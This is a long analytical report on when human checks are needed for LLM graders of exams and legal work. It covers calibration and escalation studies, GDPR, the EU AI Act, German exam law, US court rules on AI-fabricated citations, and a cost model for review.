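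Jung and colleagues built a system to compare summaries and aimed for 90% agreement with human verdicts. It reached that level in 90.8% of 1,000 test runs but gave a verdict on only 55.7% of the items. Accepting verdicts with at least 90% confidence, without calibrating that threshold on human verdicts, met the target in only 42% of runs. The models are now old, but newer ones also need calibration, because a confidence figure can't be relied on until someone has compared it with results.

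### The calculus exam

Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025), in *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, used a different signal. GPT-5 graded 342 exams at ETH Zürich, a Swiss university, with the same rubric as the teaching assistants. A statistical model then estimated how likely each student was to earn each point:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

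Here θ is the student's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the item separates stronger students from weaker ones. The risk of accepting a grade is the gap between GPT-5's score and the expected score. If a strong student has an expected score of 0.9 and GPT-5 awards 0, the risk is 0.9 and a person checks the item.

Without any filter, GPT-5's totals accounted for 85% of the variation in the assistants' totals. This rose to 89% when people graded the riskiest 19% of items. It reached 95%, which Kortemeyer and colleagues describe as human-level accuracy, only when people graded about 70% of the items. But no second person marked the exams, so the researchers could not compare the 95% with the agreement between two assistants.

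The filter worked well for one strong student who made a sign error early in a problem and then calculated correctly from the wrong result. The assistant gave credit for the later step, but GPT-5 did not. The filter flagged GPT-5's grades because they were surprisingly low. For a weak student, the same grades might have looked normal.

The strict setting would also need changes for legal work, where wrongly awarded credit is often the greater danger. The setting sent every item with no credit to a person, because earlier studies had found that AI graders reject correct work more often than they accept mistakes. GPT-5 therefore graded items alone only when it had given them at least some credit. If it gives a strong student full credit for a wrong answer, the risk in this example is only 0.1, and nobody looks at the item.

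Even in mathematics, researchers have not yet settled which cases an AI grader should send to people. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), which covers calculus quizzes by nearly 800 students, lists this question among the main unsolved problems.

### A simulation of privilege review

Sinha, Ranganathan and colleagues (2026) simulated escalation to attorneys for privileged documents in *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery*. They created 5,000 artificial documents and had two attorneys label them. An agent based on GPT-4o classified each document ten times, and the system escalated a document if its ten labels varied by more than a set threshold. Lowering the threshold sends more documents to attorneys.

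| Setting | Privileged documents wrongly cleared for release | Documents sent to attorneys |
|---|---|---|
| No escalation | 8.3% | 0% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 5.1% | 12.4% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 3.2% | 23.7% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 1.7% | 47.9% |
| Attorneys review everything | 0.4% | 100% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the share of wrongly cleared documents fell by 61%, while attorneys read fewer than a quarter of the documents. Sinha and colleagues estimate that this would save 76% of attorney hours at a risk comparable to full manual review. But by their own figures, the remaining risk is eight times as high as with full manual review, so the two are not comparable. In a collection with 300 privileged documents, about ten would be wrongly cleared instead of one.

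The main reason for caution is that the data are synthetic. Real collections contain jargon, attachments and long email chains in which only one message may be privileged, and Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their documents may not reflect these features. They also do not report how often the two attorneys agreed on the labels.

The paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. It reports a recall of 0.74 for the agent without escalation. If this means that the agent recognised 74% of the privileged documents, it missed 26%, not 8.3%. The simulation usefully illustrates the trade-off between risk and workload, but a law firm could not use its percentages to set a threshold.

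### Confident errors and average guarantees

An uncertainty signal can catch an error only when the output is uncertain. If GPT-4o labels a privileged email "not privileged" ten times out of ten, the labels do not vary, so the email will not be sent to an attorney at any threshold. The wrong verdicts that the grader in the study by Deng and colleagues repeated on all ten runs would also be missed.

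A guarantee of 90% agreement applies to the accepted cases as a group. Suppose a grader accepts 5,000 exam answers, 200 of which use unusual but defensible reasoning. It gets half of those 200 wrong, and 8% of the other 4,800. The total is 100 + 384 = 484 errors, or 9.7%, so the guarantee holds. But a candidate who used unusual reasoning had a 50% chance of a wrong grade. The guarantee also depends on new answers being similar to those used to set the threshold, and they may not be when the exam question changes.

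### Flags that do not depend on confidence

Nagl's other flags send an answer to the examiner regardless of how confident the model is. These flags include a grade near the pass mark, an unforeseen line of argument and a failed quotation check.

A margin around the pass mark that is wide enough to be useful can cover many scripts. With an average error of 2.7 points, a three-point margin around the German pass mark of 4 would include every grade from 1 to 7. Such a margin would also miss large errors, such as the 85 to 90 points GPT-4o gave the failed Polish judgments, where the pass mark was 50. A program that checked whether cited provisions exist could have flagged Claude's judgment, which relied on nonexistent articles, but not a judgment that applied a real article to the wrong problem.

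Detecting an unforeseen argument is harder because the grader has to identify that the rubric does not cover it. If the grader marks the argument as a simple mistake, it raises no flag. Human reviewers therefore also need to read a random sample of unflagged answers to find cases the grader should have flagged.

A law school or firm could measure how often its reviewers catch a grader's mistakes by planting wrong machine grades among the ones they check. Nagl notes that large exam programmes similarly mix scripts with known marks into the pile to detect examiners whose standards drift. If reviewers corrected 40 of 50 planted errors, their estimated catch rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 66% to 90%. The planted grades would need convincing reasons and would have to look like the machine's other proposed grades, since reviewers who recognise a test will read more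 carefully than usual.

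## What the law requires of human decision-makers

Some laws require a person to take part in an evaluation, regardless of how many errors that person would catch. Most of these laws predate LLM graders, so whether they apply depends on the effect of a decision, the purpose of a system, the office the decision-maker holds or a signature. The same LLM grader may fall under several of these laws or none.

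| Trigger | Main rule | What a person must do | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decision with serious effects on someone | Article 22 GDPR | Take a meaningful part in the decision, unless an exception applies | In force |
| A use on the EU's high-risk list | AI Act | Oversee the system, with the power to override it | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| An exam that controls access to a profession | German examination law | Read every script and decide the grade | In force |
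| A signed filing in a US federal court | Rule 11 | Make a reasonable inquiry before signing | In force |
| Legal work for a client | Professional rules | Check as much as competent work requires | In force, with new citation rules proposed in two US states |

### Decisions about a person

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions that a machine makes alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that the article applies only if there is a decision, it is based solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

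A failing grade in a state law exam would meet the last condition because it can keep a candidate out of the profession, but a mark on a practice exam probably would not. The GDPR covers exam grading because, as Nagl notes, a candidate's answers and the examiner's comments on them are personal data.

The 2023 case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told the woman her score and outlined its method, but kept the details secret and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

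The Court rejected this argument. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. If a lender draws strongly on a score, producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22. Otherwise the applicant would have no one to ask for an explanation, because the agency would not be the decision-maker and the bank would not know how the agency calculated the score.

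The Court also held that Article 22 is a prohibition, so an organisation can break it even if nobody complains. The prohibition does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision.

The GDPR would therefore allow a country to pass a law under which a model grades exams alone and a person steps in when a candidate objects. Without such a law, a university would struggle to rely on the other exceptions. Automated grading is hardly necessary if examiners can do the work, and consent is doubtful if a candidate who refuses cannot take the exam.

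### Why approving an unread grade may not be enough

Suppose an examiner receives 200 scripts with a model's proposed grades, reads none of them and approves every grade in 20 minutes. Formally, the examiner decided every grade, but they spent an average of six seconds on each and had no basis for disagreeing with the model.

The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes processing as automated if it happens "without human intervention". A single click might count as intervention under a literal reading, but the SCHUFA ruling suggests otherwise, because the Court considered how much the score determined the outcome even though a bank formally made the final decision. Guidance that EU data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 also requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the result,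 and treats token involvement as insufficient.

The ruling does not fully settle the question for exams. The Court was concerned about a gap in protection that arises when one organisation produces the score and another uses it. A university that runs its own grader is responsible for both steps, so the candidate knows whom to ask. Exam grading is closer to the case the Court decided if a company supplies the grades and the university adopts them.

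On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection authority applied the Court's reasoning to AI systems that prepare decisions for people, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. Nagl likewise concludes that an examiner who adopts a model's grade as given risks making a solely automated decision, but considers it unsettled how much review is enough.

A high rate of agreement with the model does not prove that the examiner failed to review its grades, since the model may have been right. If the examiner recorded a grade before seeing the model's, that record would be much better evidence of a real decision.

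EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* reports that the UK has replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D in its own version of the GDPR. The new text makes meaningful human involvement an express criterion. The European Commission proposed amendments to the EU GDPR in November 2025, and Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks them in the text of the regulation. Article 22 was still in force in the EU in September 2026, according to EdLaw.

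### What the person can ask to have explained

People subject to an automated decision can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means in a case where a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the judgment, summarises the requirements. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how, and handing over an algorithm is not enough. It may be appropriate to say how far different data would have changed the result. If the organisation invokes trade secrets, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides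 how much the person may see.

Giving a candidate the LLM grader's prompt and the model's name would probably not meet this standard. It would be more useful to explain that the answer left out a decisive exception, and how many points it would have earned by including it.

The model's own comments may not be a reliable source for such an explanation. In the Thai bar exam study, GPT-5.4 Mini's comments contradicted its marks, so a candidate could not have learned from the comments how the model reached those marks. The university could test an explanation by adding the missing exception to the answer and having the model regrade it.

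### Uses that the EU classifies as high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems by their intended purpose. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including the evaluation of learning outcomes. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* explains that this use is high-risk because such systems can determine the course of a person's education and career, and with it their ability to earn a living.

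The AI Act's high-risk education category covers formal institutions at all levels and non-formal ones, such as those for adult and continuing education, according to a presentation published by Media and Learning (2026). It also covers evaluations that steer a student's learning, so a university's practice-exam grader can be high-risk even though its marks are too minor for Article 22 GDPR to apply.

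An entrance exam for a public office, such as the Polish one, would fit better under the Annex III entry on evaluating job candidates. In the Polish study, GPT-4o graded only texts written by other models, so it did not evaluate any learners or candidates.

For high-risk systems, the Act divides duties between the provider, usually the developer, and the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to Nagl, providers must manage risks, document and log the system, and make it accurate and resistant to manipulation. A university that deploys a grader must appoint competent overseers with the authority to intervene, keep the logs and tell candidates about the system. A public university must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. Candidates may demand an explanation of the system's role in a decision.

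Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override the output. It does not require a person to check every result, except in remote biometric identification, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The Act has no equivalent rule for exam grading, so it alone would not prevent a university from having staff read only some of the scripts.

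### AI tools in courts

Annex III also covers systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* gives examples.

| Tool used by a court | Commission's classification |
|---|---|
| Drafts a judgment or part of its reasoning | High-risk |
| Drafts small-claims decisions from templates and case data | High-risk |
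| Analyses the facts and selects precedents that fit them | High-risk |
| Recommends whether a claim is admissible, beyond technical checks | High-risk |
| Sorts new claims into types, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt |
| Compares a judge's finished draft with the file and lists facts it does not address | Exempt |
| Builds a timeline from the evidence without evaluating it | Outside the category |
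| Verifies that a party has paid the court fee | Outside the category |

The tool that compares a draft with the file is the closest of these to an LLM grader. It is exempt only if it does not assess credibility, suggest answers to factual questions or otherwise materially influence the judge's findings. A system that scored the judge's legal reasoning and proposed corrections would do much more than compare documents and would probably be high-risk.

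In an experiment by Karp and colleagues, models extracted dates and fees from Polish appeals. This is a borderline case for exemption. Extraction resembles the exempt tasks, but the same system also drafted the formal part of the judgment, and the Commission assesses such combinations as a whole if their joint output can influence the decision. The classification would also depend on whether Poland's National Appeal Chamber counts as a judicial authority.

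### The exception for preparatory tasks

Article 6(3) of the AI Act exempts some systems that would otherwise be high-risk. According to the law firm Freshfields, providers assess for themselves whether a system qualifies, and it needs to meet only one of four conditions. The system must perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, detect departures from earlier decision patterns, or do preparatory work for an assessment.

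The exception for decision patterns does not cover a system meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. A recital to the Act, which helps courts interpret it, gives an example of what the exception can cover, which is software that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual pattern of marks.

The Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement does not affect whether a system counts as high-risk, so having a person involved does not qualify it for the exemption, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026). The way people use a system can only help to show that its purpose is preparatory or procedural.

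Nagl thinks a proposed grade is unlikely to qualify, even if an examiner reviews it, because the proposal influences the examiner's decision. A university would have a better case with a tool that checks for inconsistencies after the examiner has graded every script. This order also protects the examiner from anchoring on the tool's output.

Even then, the Article 6(3) exemption might not apply, because it excludes systems that profile people. The GDPR defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, and grading exam performance arguably fits that definition. Providers who rely on the exemption must also document their assessment that it applies and register the system in an EU database.

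The Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May 2026 and opened a consultation on them, according to Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026). The guidelines show how the Commission interprets the Act, but the Court of Justice has the final authority to interpret it.

### The postponement to December 2027

The duties for high-risk uses in Annex III were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council postponed them to 2 December 2027 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*), partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late.

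For systems already on the market or in use by then, the duties will apply only after a significant change in design, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private law school that adopts an existing grader in November 2027 could therefore use it indefinitely without these duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. Replacing the underlying model might count as a significant change, and the Brazilian essay study showed that it can shift marks considerably.

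Providers and deployers of any AI system must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. Before the July 2026 regulation softened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

### German examiners must read every script

German examination law goes further than either EU regulation. Exams that control access to a profession affect the freedom of occupation guaranteed by the German constitution. Nagl summarises court rulings that require examiners to personally and directly acquaint themselves with each script and evaluate it independently.

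Sampling and escalation cannot satisfy this duty. If a model graded 70% of the scripts on its own and sent the rest to an examiner, most candidates would not have received the evaluation the law requires, even if every grade was correct. An examiner who reads only the model's comments does not satisfy the duty either.

The law allows examiners to use aids, such as a point scheme from which they may depart. Federal constitutional law does not forbid a second examiner from seeing the first examiner's grade, so it may also be lawful for an examiner to see a model's proposal before deciding. But this is only an analogy, because the rulings concern two human examiners who each had to evaluate the script.

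The duty continues after the exam. Candidates are entitled to the essential reasons for their grade, though not to a justification of every point. If they raise substantiated objections, the same examiners must reconsider the grade, and no other body may do it for them. An examiner who had only approved the model's grade would have no evaluation of their own to reconsider.

When courts review exam grades, they check in full whether the examiner marked a defensible answer as wrong. They leave judgements about persuasiveness and structure largely to the examiner, but check that the examiner read the script completely and correctly and applied the same standards to everyone. An LLM grader that rejects an unusual but defensible solution would therefore make the kind of mistake that courts review most closely.

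Nagl cites US court decisions that defer to professors' academic judgement and infers that professors must still evaluate work substantively when a model assists them. The argument is reasonable, since deference makes little sense if no professor exercised any judgement. However, those decisions limit what courts may review and do not establish a duty to read every exam.

### Judges remain responsible for their decisions

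A recital to the AI Act states that AI may support judges but that humans must make the final decisions. Official guidance for judges in England and Wales, first issued in December 2023, makes them personally responsible for material produced in their name. Neither text prescribes how a judge should check a model's output.

California requires its courts to adopt policies on generative AI that address invented output, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), a study of how models handle missing legal authority. A public list of cases with AI errors includes judges' own orders.

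### Signatures on court filings

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires lawyers to sign the documents they file in US federal court. By signing, a lawyer certifies that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that the legal arguments have support in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it. People who represent themselves make the same certification. A court can impose sanctions for a violation even if the opposing party does not ask for them.

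*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) is the best-known application of this rule to AI. Two lawyers had filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned them and wrote, as Hicks recounts, that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'". The lawyers violated the rule by presenting the cases to the court without a proper inquiry, not by using ChatGPT.

Courts now deal with such cases regularly. Hicks reports more than 2,000 decisions worldwide involving AI-fabricated material, based on a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers. Demir counts 2,203 matters, of which 1,264 (57%) date from 2026. Appeals courts have responded with fines, orders to pay fees and referrals to the bar.

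The count shows that courts enforce the duty, but not how often lawyers break it. It includes only errors that someone noticed and a court recorded, and the total number of filings written with AI is unknown. Part of the increase may come from wider AI use or closer checking by courts and opponents.

In 933 of the matters (42%), someone had cited a real authority for a proposition it did not support. Checking only that the authority exists would not have caught these errors. Using a specialised legal product is no defence either. Demir describes filings that a federal court reviewed in October 2026. Their author had taken propositions from an AI tool in the legal database Westlaw without confirming them.

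Rule 11 does not specify how a lawyer must check a citation, so an LLM grader can be part of the inquiry, but relying on it alone would be risky. In Demir's tests, six language models had to identify the holding of a cited case. When the correct holding was missing from the options, they chose a wrong one 38% to 86% of the time instead of answering that none applied.

### The proposals in California and Texas

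Two US states have proposed more explicit duties. Demir reports that the State Bar of California wants to amend its rule on candour towards courts to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Under the Texas proposal, anyone who signs a filing would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated.

The California proposal regulates the lawyer's work, so a lawyer who checked nothing could violate it even if every citation was correct. The Texas proposal, at least as Demir summarises it, concerns the content of the filing. Both would probably clarify the law more than change it, since courts already punish unverified citations under existing rules.

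Neither proposal, as summarised, addresses legal authority that a brief leaves out. The American Bar Association's model rules partly cover this by requiring lawyers to disclose directly adverse authority from the controlling jurisdiction if the opponent has not done so.

### Work that never reaches a court

Rule 11 does not cover most legal work, such as drafting contracts and advising clients, but lawyers still owe their clients competent work. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies that duty to lawyers' use of generative AI. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own binding rules.

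Under the opinion, how much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses an AI tool to summarise a large number of contracts need not necessarily read them all if the lawyer has compared the tool's summaries with a smaller set of contracts and found them accurate. The opinion accepts prior validation as a partial substitute for checking each result, much as courts accept sampling in document review. It does not specify how large the test must be or what error rate is acceptable.

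### Proposed Rule 707 on machine-generated evidence

A party might also offer an LLM's evaluation as evidence, for example to show that thousands of contracts contain the same defect. The federal judiciary's rules committee published proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for comment in August 2025. The rule would require machine-generated evidence offered without an expert witness to meet the standard for expert testimony, including sufficient data and a reliable method that fits the case.

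The rule is not in force and, under the federal rule-making timetable, could not take effect before December 2027. It would require the method to be reliable, but would not require a person to verify each result. An LLM grader with good validation data might therefore pass, while a lawyer's supervision alone might not be enough.

### Uses that no specific rule reaches

None of these rules requires a person to check the grades in a benchmark that ranks AI systems. Such a benchmark is not used to make decisions about people or to evaluate learners, and the AI Act does not apply to systems developed and used solely for scientific research. The position is similar for a legal publisher that has a model grade its search results, or a law firm that uses test scores to choose software.

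The AI Act's high-risk duties also do not apply to a law firm that uses an LLM grader to review its own drafts. The justice category covers tools used by or on behalf of judicial authorities, and according to Cuatrecasas, the draft guidelines exclude lawyers' own tools. If the draft is a memo that never reaches a court, only a lawyer's general duties apply. A client who loses a claim because of a defective memo may be able to sue the firm, but only after the loss has occurred.

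Feedback on practice exams is largely unregulated for now. It seldom affects a student enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, and the German duty to read every script applies to exams that control access to a profession. AI graders used by EU universities will come under the AI Act's high-risk duties from December 2027, with extra time for older systems. A study app that students buy for themselves may not be covered, because the Act's education category concerns systems used in the context of an institution.

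## Deciding which evaluations need a human check

The law determines what human checking a German state exam or a signed court filing needs. For most other evaluations, the institution using the grader has to decide how much a person should check. Lawyers and researchers have defended four answers.

### A person checks everything

Karp and colleagues want human verification throughout the legal sector, because legal work has to be right every time. Nagl wants it for exams that count towards a qualification, but not for practice feedback or benchmarks. The main argument is that each grade affects one person, and an error rate measured across a group doesn't show whose grade is wrong. If a grader wrongly fails 1% of 2,000 candidates, 20 people lose a pass they had earned, and nobody can tell which 20 without reading the scripts.

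Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, gives a reason for human grading that does not depend on error rates. In ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence can be used for grading law school exams*, he cites "a procedural fairness reason" for professors to grade first and then use AI to look for discrepancies. Students expect a human to grade their exams, and he considers it unfair to change that without their agreement. He also doubts that students are free to object, given the power professors have over them.

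This position's weakest assumptions are that human checks work and that people have time for them. Reviewers miss errors, and in the Redgrave document review they also rejected a third of the relevant documents. Having attorneys check all 5,369 answers in *Legal Research Bench* would take a lot of time and would not protect any client. Schwarcz's argument rests partly on students' expectations, which a school could change by announcing its grading method before students choose a course.

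### A validated grader with spot checks

Jack Graves, a law professor at Syracuse University, uses AI as the lead grader, according to ABA Journal. He develops rubrics with it and gives it model answers and work he has already graded. At first he redid nearly all of its grading, but now he only spot-checks it. He reports no meaningful statistical difference between its scores and his own, and believes it is more consistent than he is. Courts that accept sampling in document review reason similarly that once tests have shown a system works, people can monitor it instead of repeating its work.

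Graves reports one outright hallucination in more than 1,000 interactions, but he does not vet every interaction and may have missed others. An LLM grader can also reject a defensible argument without hallucinating. Even if a professor checks 50 random grades and finds no mistakes, the true error rate could still be almost 6%.

The initial validation may also have been too favourable. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of software tasks, reports that when human raters disagree, comparing LLM graders with a pooled human label often makes the graders appear to match or surpass humans. Several studies of legal graders use this kind of comparison.

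### People for the doubtful cases

Jung and colleagues argue that a grader should decide only when it is confident enough. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) applies this idea to factual questions. The grader first relies on its own knowledge. If it is too uncertain, it searches the web and tries again, and if it is still too uncertain, it leaves the case for a person. The researchers set both uncertainty thresholds on cases with known answers, to keep the error rate among accepted verdicts below a chosen limit. The error rate stayed below that limit on average in all 32 combinations of graders, answering models and datasets. If a grader can limit its errors this way, having a person check every verdict it accepts seems wasteful.

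Strict error limits leave the graders little to decide. With a limit of 5%, they accepted between 0% and 21% of the answers, depending on the combination. With a limit of 20%, they accepted between 14% and 100%, but few law firms would tolerate errors in a fifth of accepted verdicts. These graders were small open models, and stronger ones would probably accept more.

Stronger models still make confident mistakes. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) asked models to choose the better of two answers and state their confidence. On two benchmarks, 41% and 25% of GPT-6's errors had a stated confidence of at least 90%, as did 53% and 68% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A rule that sent only verdicts below 90% confidence to a person would have missed all these errors. The models gave no explanations and used little reasoning effort, so other settings might produce better results.

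Confidence was even less useful when the models had no reference answer. GPT-5.4 checked general answers for hallucinations, and half of the answers contained one. It matched the human labels 56% of the time, barely better than guessing, but its average confidence was 96%. A grader that reviews a live legal draft without a reference answer faces a similar task.

### The machine as the fairer grader

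Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, questions whether human grades are the right standard. In the law school's *Can AI Grade Exams Better Than a Law Professor?*, he argues that an exam has a range of reasonable grades rather than a single objective one. Human graders tire, and the mark they give one script influences the next. He expects AI to be "more consistent and therefore fair". Nagl also cites research in which German state exam grades differed by the candidates' gender and by the origin of their names. These differences are a reason to doubt that human grading treats everyone equally, though they do not prove bias.

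The best evidence for this position comes from experiments in which models decided cases. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026) repeated an experiment first run with 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. Participants heard a simulated appeal by a military leader convicted of aiding war crimes. The legal issue was whether a conviction required him to have directed his support specifically towards the crimes. Some participants received a precedent that favoured upholding the conviction, and others one that favoured reversing it. The defendant was either remorseful and committed to reconciliation or openly contemptuous of the tribunal, a difference meant to be legally irrelevant.

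GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. It generally followed the precedent, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. When the precedent supported the conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time. About 91% of the students and 40% of the judges upheld it. The judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. Three of them reached a decision that contradicted their reasoning, which GPT-4o never did.

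When the researchers repeated the experiment with the same settings, GPT-4o's overall pattern stayed the same, but 24 of the 100 individual outcomes changed. GPT-4o had also worked from summaries of the longest documents. Newer models were closer to the students than to the judges in 10 of 12 further tests. But some that read the full documents did react to the defendant's character, and one treated the sympathetic defendant more harshly.

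Posner and Saran see no objective standard for deciding whether the judges or GPT-4o did better. They suspect the judges did, because otherwise students would be better judges than professionals. That inference is weak, since experienced judges can be better overall and still give too much weight to sympathy. But the precedent was not binding, so the judges were free to depart from it.

The result was clearer in Posner and Saran's *Silicon Formalism* (2026). GPT-5 and 61 federal judges had to decide whether a car accident case fell under Kansas law, which caps damages for pain and suffering, or Nebraska law, which does not. Wyoming applies the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a more flexible standard, which in this case pointed to the state where both parties lived. GPT-5 chose the legally correct law in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time,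 about as often as by guessing.

Some of the judges' departures may have been legitimate, because a flexible standard leaves room for discretion. The judges were 32 percentage points less likely to follow South Dakota's standard than Wyoming's rule. The experiment also gave everyone settled facts, so it did not test how a model would handle conflicting testimony.

The fairness argument is weakest when a model consistently applies the wrong rule. In the same study, an older model, GPT-4.1, always applied the law of the state where the parties lived, which was right in every South Dakota case and wrong in every Wyoming case. It treated all parties alike but was wrong half the time. A widely used model with this kind of misconception could misgrade thousands of classes, while a professor would misgrade only one.

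Exam grades cannot be checked against an agreed correct answer. University of Minnesota Law School's *Dan Schwarcz* (2025) reports his view that the AI grades may have been more accurate than the professors', but that nobody can know which were better. This uncertainty supports using the model as a second reader. If its grade differs sharply from the professor's, someone should reread the exam, whichever grade is right. Posner also favours this use and does not propose replacing professors.

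### When a check is worth its cost

For some evaluations, the main question is whether a check prevents more loss than it costs. A person should check an accepted item if

p × c × L > K

Here p is the chance that an accepted item is defective, c is the chance that the reviewer notices the defect, L is the loss if nobody does, and K is the cost of the check.

Suppose 2% of the memos a grader passes are defective, a lawyer notices 70% of defects, and a review costs $200. If a defect causes a loss of $50,000, the expected benefit of a review is 0.02 × 0.70 × $50,000 = $700, so the firm should check each memo. If the loss is only $100, the expected benefit is $1.40, far less than the review costs. The review breaks even at a loss of about $14,300.

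The benefit shrinks if reviewers become less attentive. With a loss of $50,000:

| Chance that the reviewer notices (c) | Expected loss prevented per memo | Expected loss remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | $700 | $300 |
| 20% | $200 | $800 |
| 10% | $100 | $900 |

Below 20%, the review costs more than it saves, but releasing the memos unchecked is still unsafe because each carries an expected loss of $1,000. The firm needs a better check, such as having the lawyer review each memo without seeing the grade first.

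A cheap check can pass the test and still be a poor choice. If a quick skim costs $10 and catches 5% of defects, it prevents an expected loss of $50 per memo, for a net gain of $40, compared with $500 for the full review. A firm should therefore compare the net gains of several kinds of check, after subtracting the cost of sound work that reviewers wrongly reject.

The same calculation can justify checking only flagged cases. Suppose the loss from a defective memo is $10,000. A review prevents an average loss of $140, which is less than its $200 cost. But suppose the grader flags a fifth of the memos, and 8% of those are defective compared with 0.5% of the rest. A review then prevents an average loss of $560 for a flagged memo and $35 for an unflagged one. The firm should check only the flagged memos, provided that the flags separate risky work from safe work.

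To keep p up to date, the firm also needs to check a random sample of the accepted memos from time to time.

L should also include losses to other people, because a law firm that counts only its own losses will check too few evaluations. The firm pays for the review, while the client may bear most of the loss from a defective memo.

### Reasons that do not depend on cost

People affected by a decision may be entitled to reasons. A model can write plausible ones, but in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner points out that they may not be what produced its decision. The *Judge AI* experiment suggests that human judges' reasons can also be incomplete, because sympathy seemed to influence their decisions but did not appear in their reasons. A human check ensures that someone has examined the reasons, adopted them and can answer questions about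 them, although it cannot guarantee that they are sincere.

The human reviewer is also accountable. A professional body can discipline a lawyer, and an appeal court can correct a judge, but neither can hold a model to account. Accountability requires real control, so naming a reviewer who has no time to read the work only provides someone to blame.

Equal treatment can be a reason for or against human review. A single model with a single rubric may apply a standard more evenly than ten tired examiners. If people review only flagged scripts, however, only some candidates benefit from a human reading. As Nagl argues, a correction to the rubric must also be applied to every script it affects.

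Finally, people need a way to contest a decision with someone who can change it. A human review on request may be enough for this, so an evaluation does not always need a human check in advance. But a review on request cannot correct an error that nobody reports, such as a pass given to work that should have failed.

### Seven uses

The table combines the cost calculation with these other reasons.

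| Use | What a person should check | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models on a benchmark | A sample of each system's answers | Different error rates for different systems, or very close scores |
| Practice feedback | A sample, and any grade a student questions | A trial of its effect on learning |
| Graded exams | Every script | Low error rates on new exams with unusual answers, and a law that permits machine grading |
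| Internal review of a draft | Flagged drafts if a lawyer will still review the work, and every draft if a pass releases it | The false-pass rate on subtle defects |
| Court filing | Every filing | Better tools could shorten the check but not replace it |
| Document production | A sample of all documents, and every potentially privileged one before release | Low recall in the sample, or strong results on real privileged documents |
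| Deciding a claim | Every decision, with a possible exception for small, mechanical claims | Tests on real disputes with contested facts |

On a benchmark of 413 questions, one wrong grade changes a system's score by about a quarter of a percentage point, so checking every grade is not worthwhile. No individual is owed an explanation for a grade either. Equal treatment matters to the companies whose products are ranked, so the sample that people check should include answers from every system. If the difference between two systems' scores is within the grader's margin of error, people should grade more of those systems' answers or the benchmark should report a tie.

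Practice feedback also has low stakes, and demand for it is growing. Nagl reports that the American Bar Association now requires every course in the first third of a law degree to include at least one formative assessment, meaning one designed to help students improve. Al Zubaer and colleagues developed their grader partly for students who want to test themselves, and *Grading Machines* (Cope, Frankenreiter and colleagues, 2026) suggests using models for ungraded midterms and practice exams. An overly generous mark can still mislead a student about how much to revise, so the feedback should indicate how uncertain it is. If a trial showed that students learned less from model feedback than from tutors, tutors should check more of it.

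An exam grade can decide someone's career, and reading a script takes little effort in comparison. Candidates also need reasons for their grade and a way to object to it. The examiner should therefore grade every script before using the model, then reread those where the two grades differ widely. Nagl argues that exam regulations should specify the model's role beforehand. Lower error rates would weaken the practical argument for reading every script, but candidates would still have a legal right to an examiner's own evaluation.

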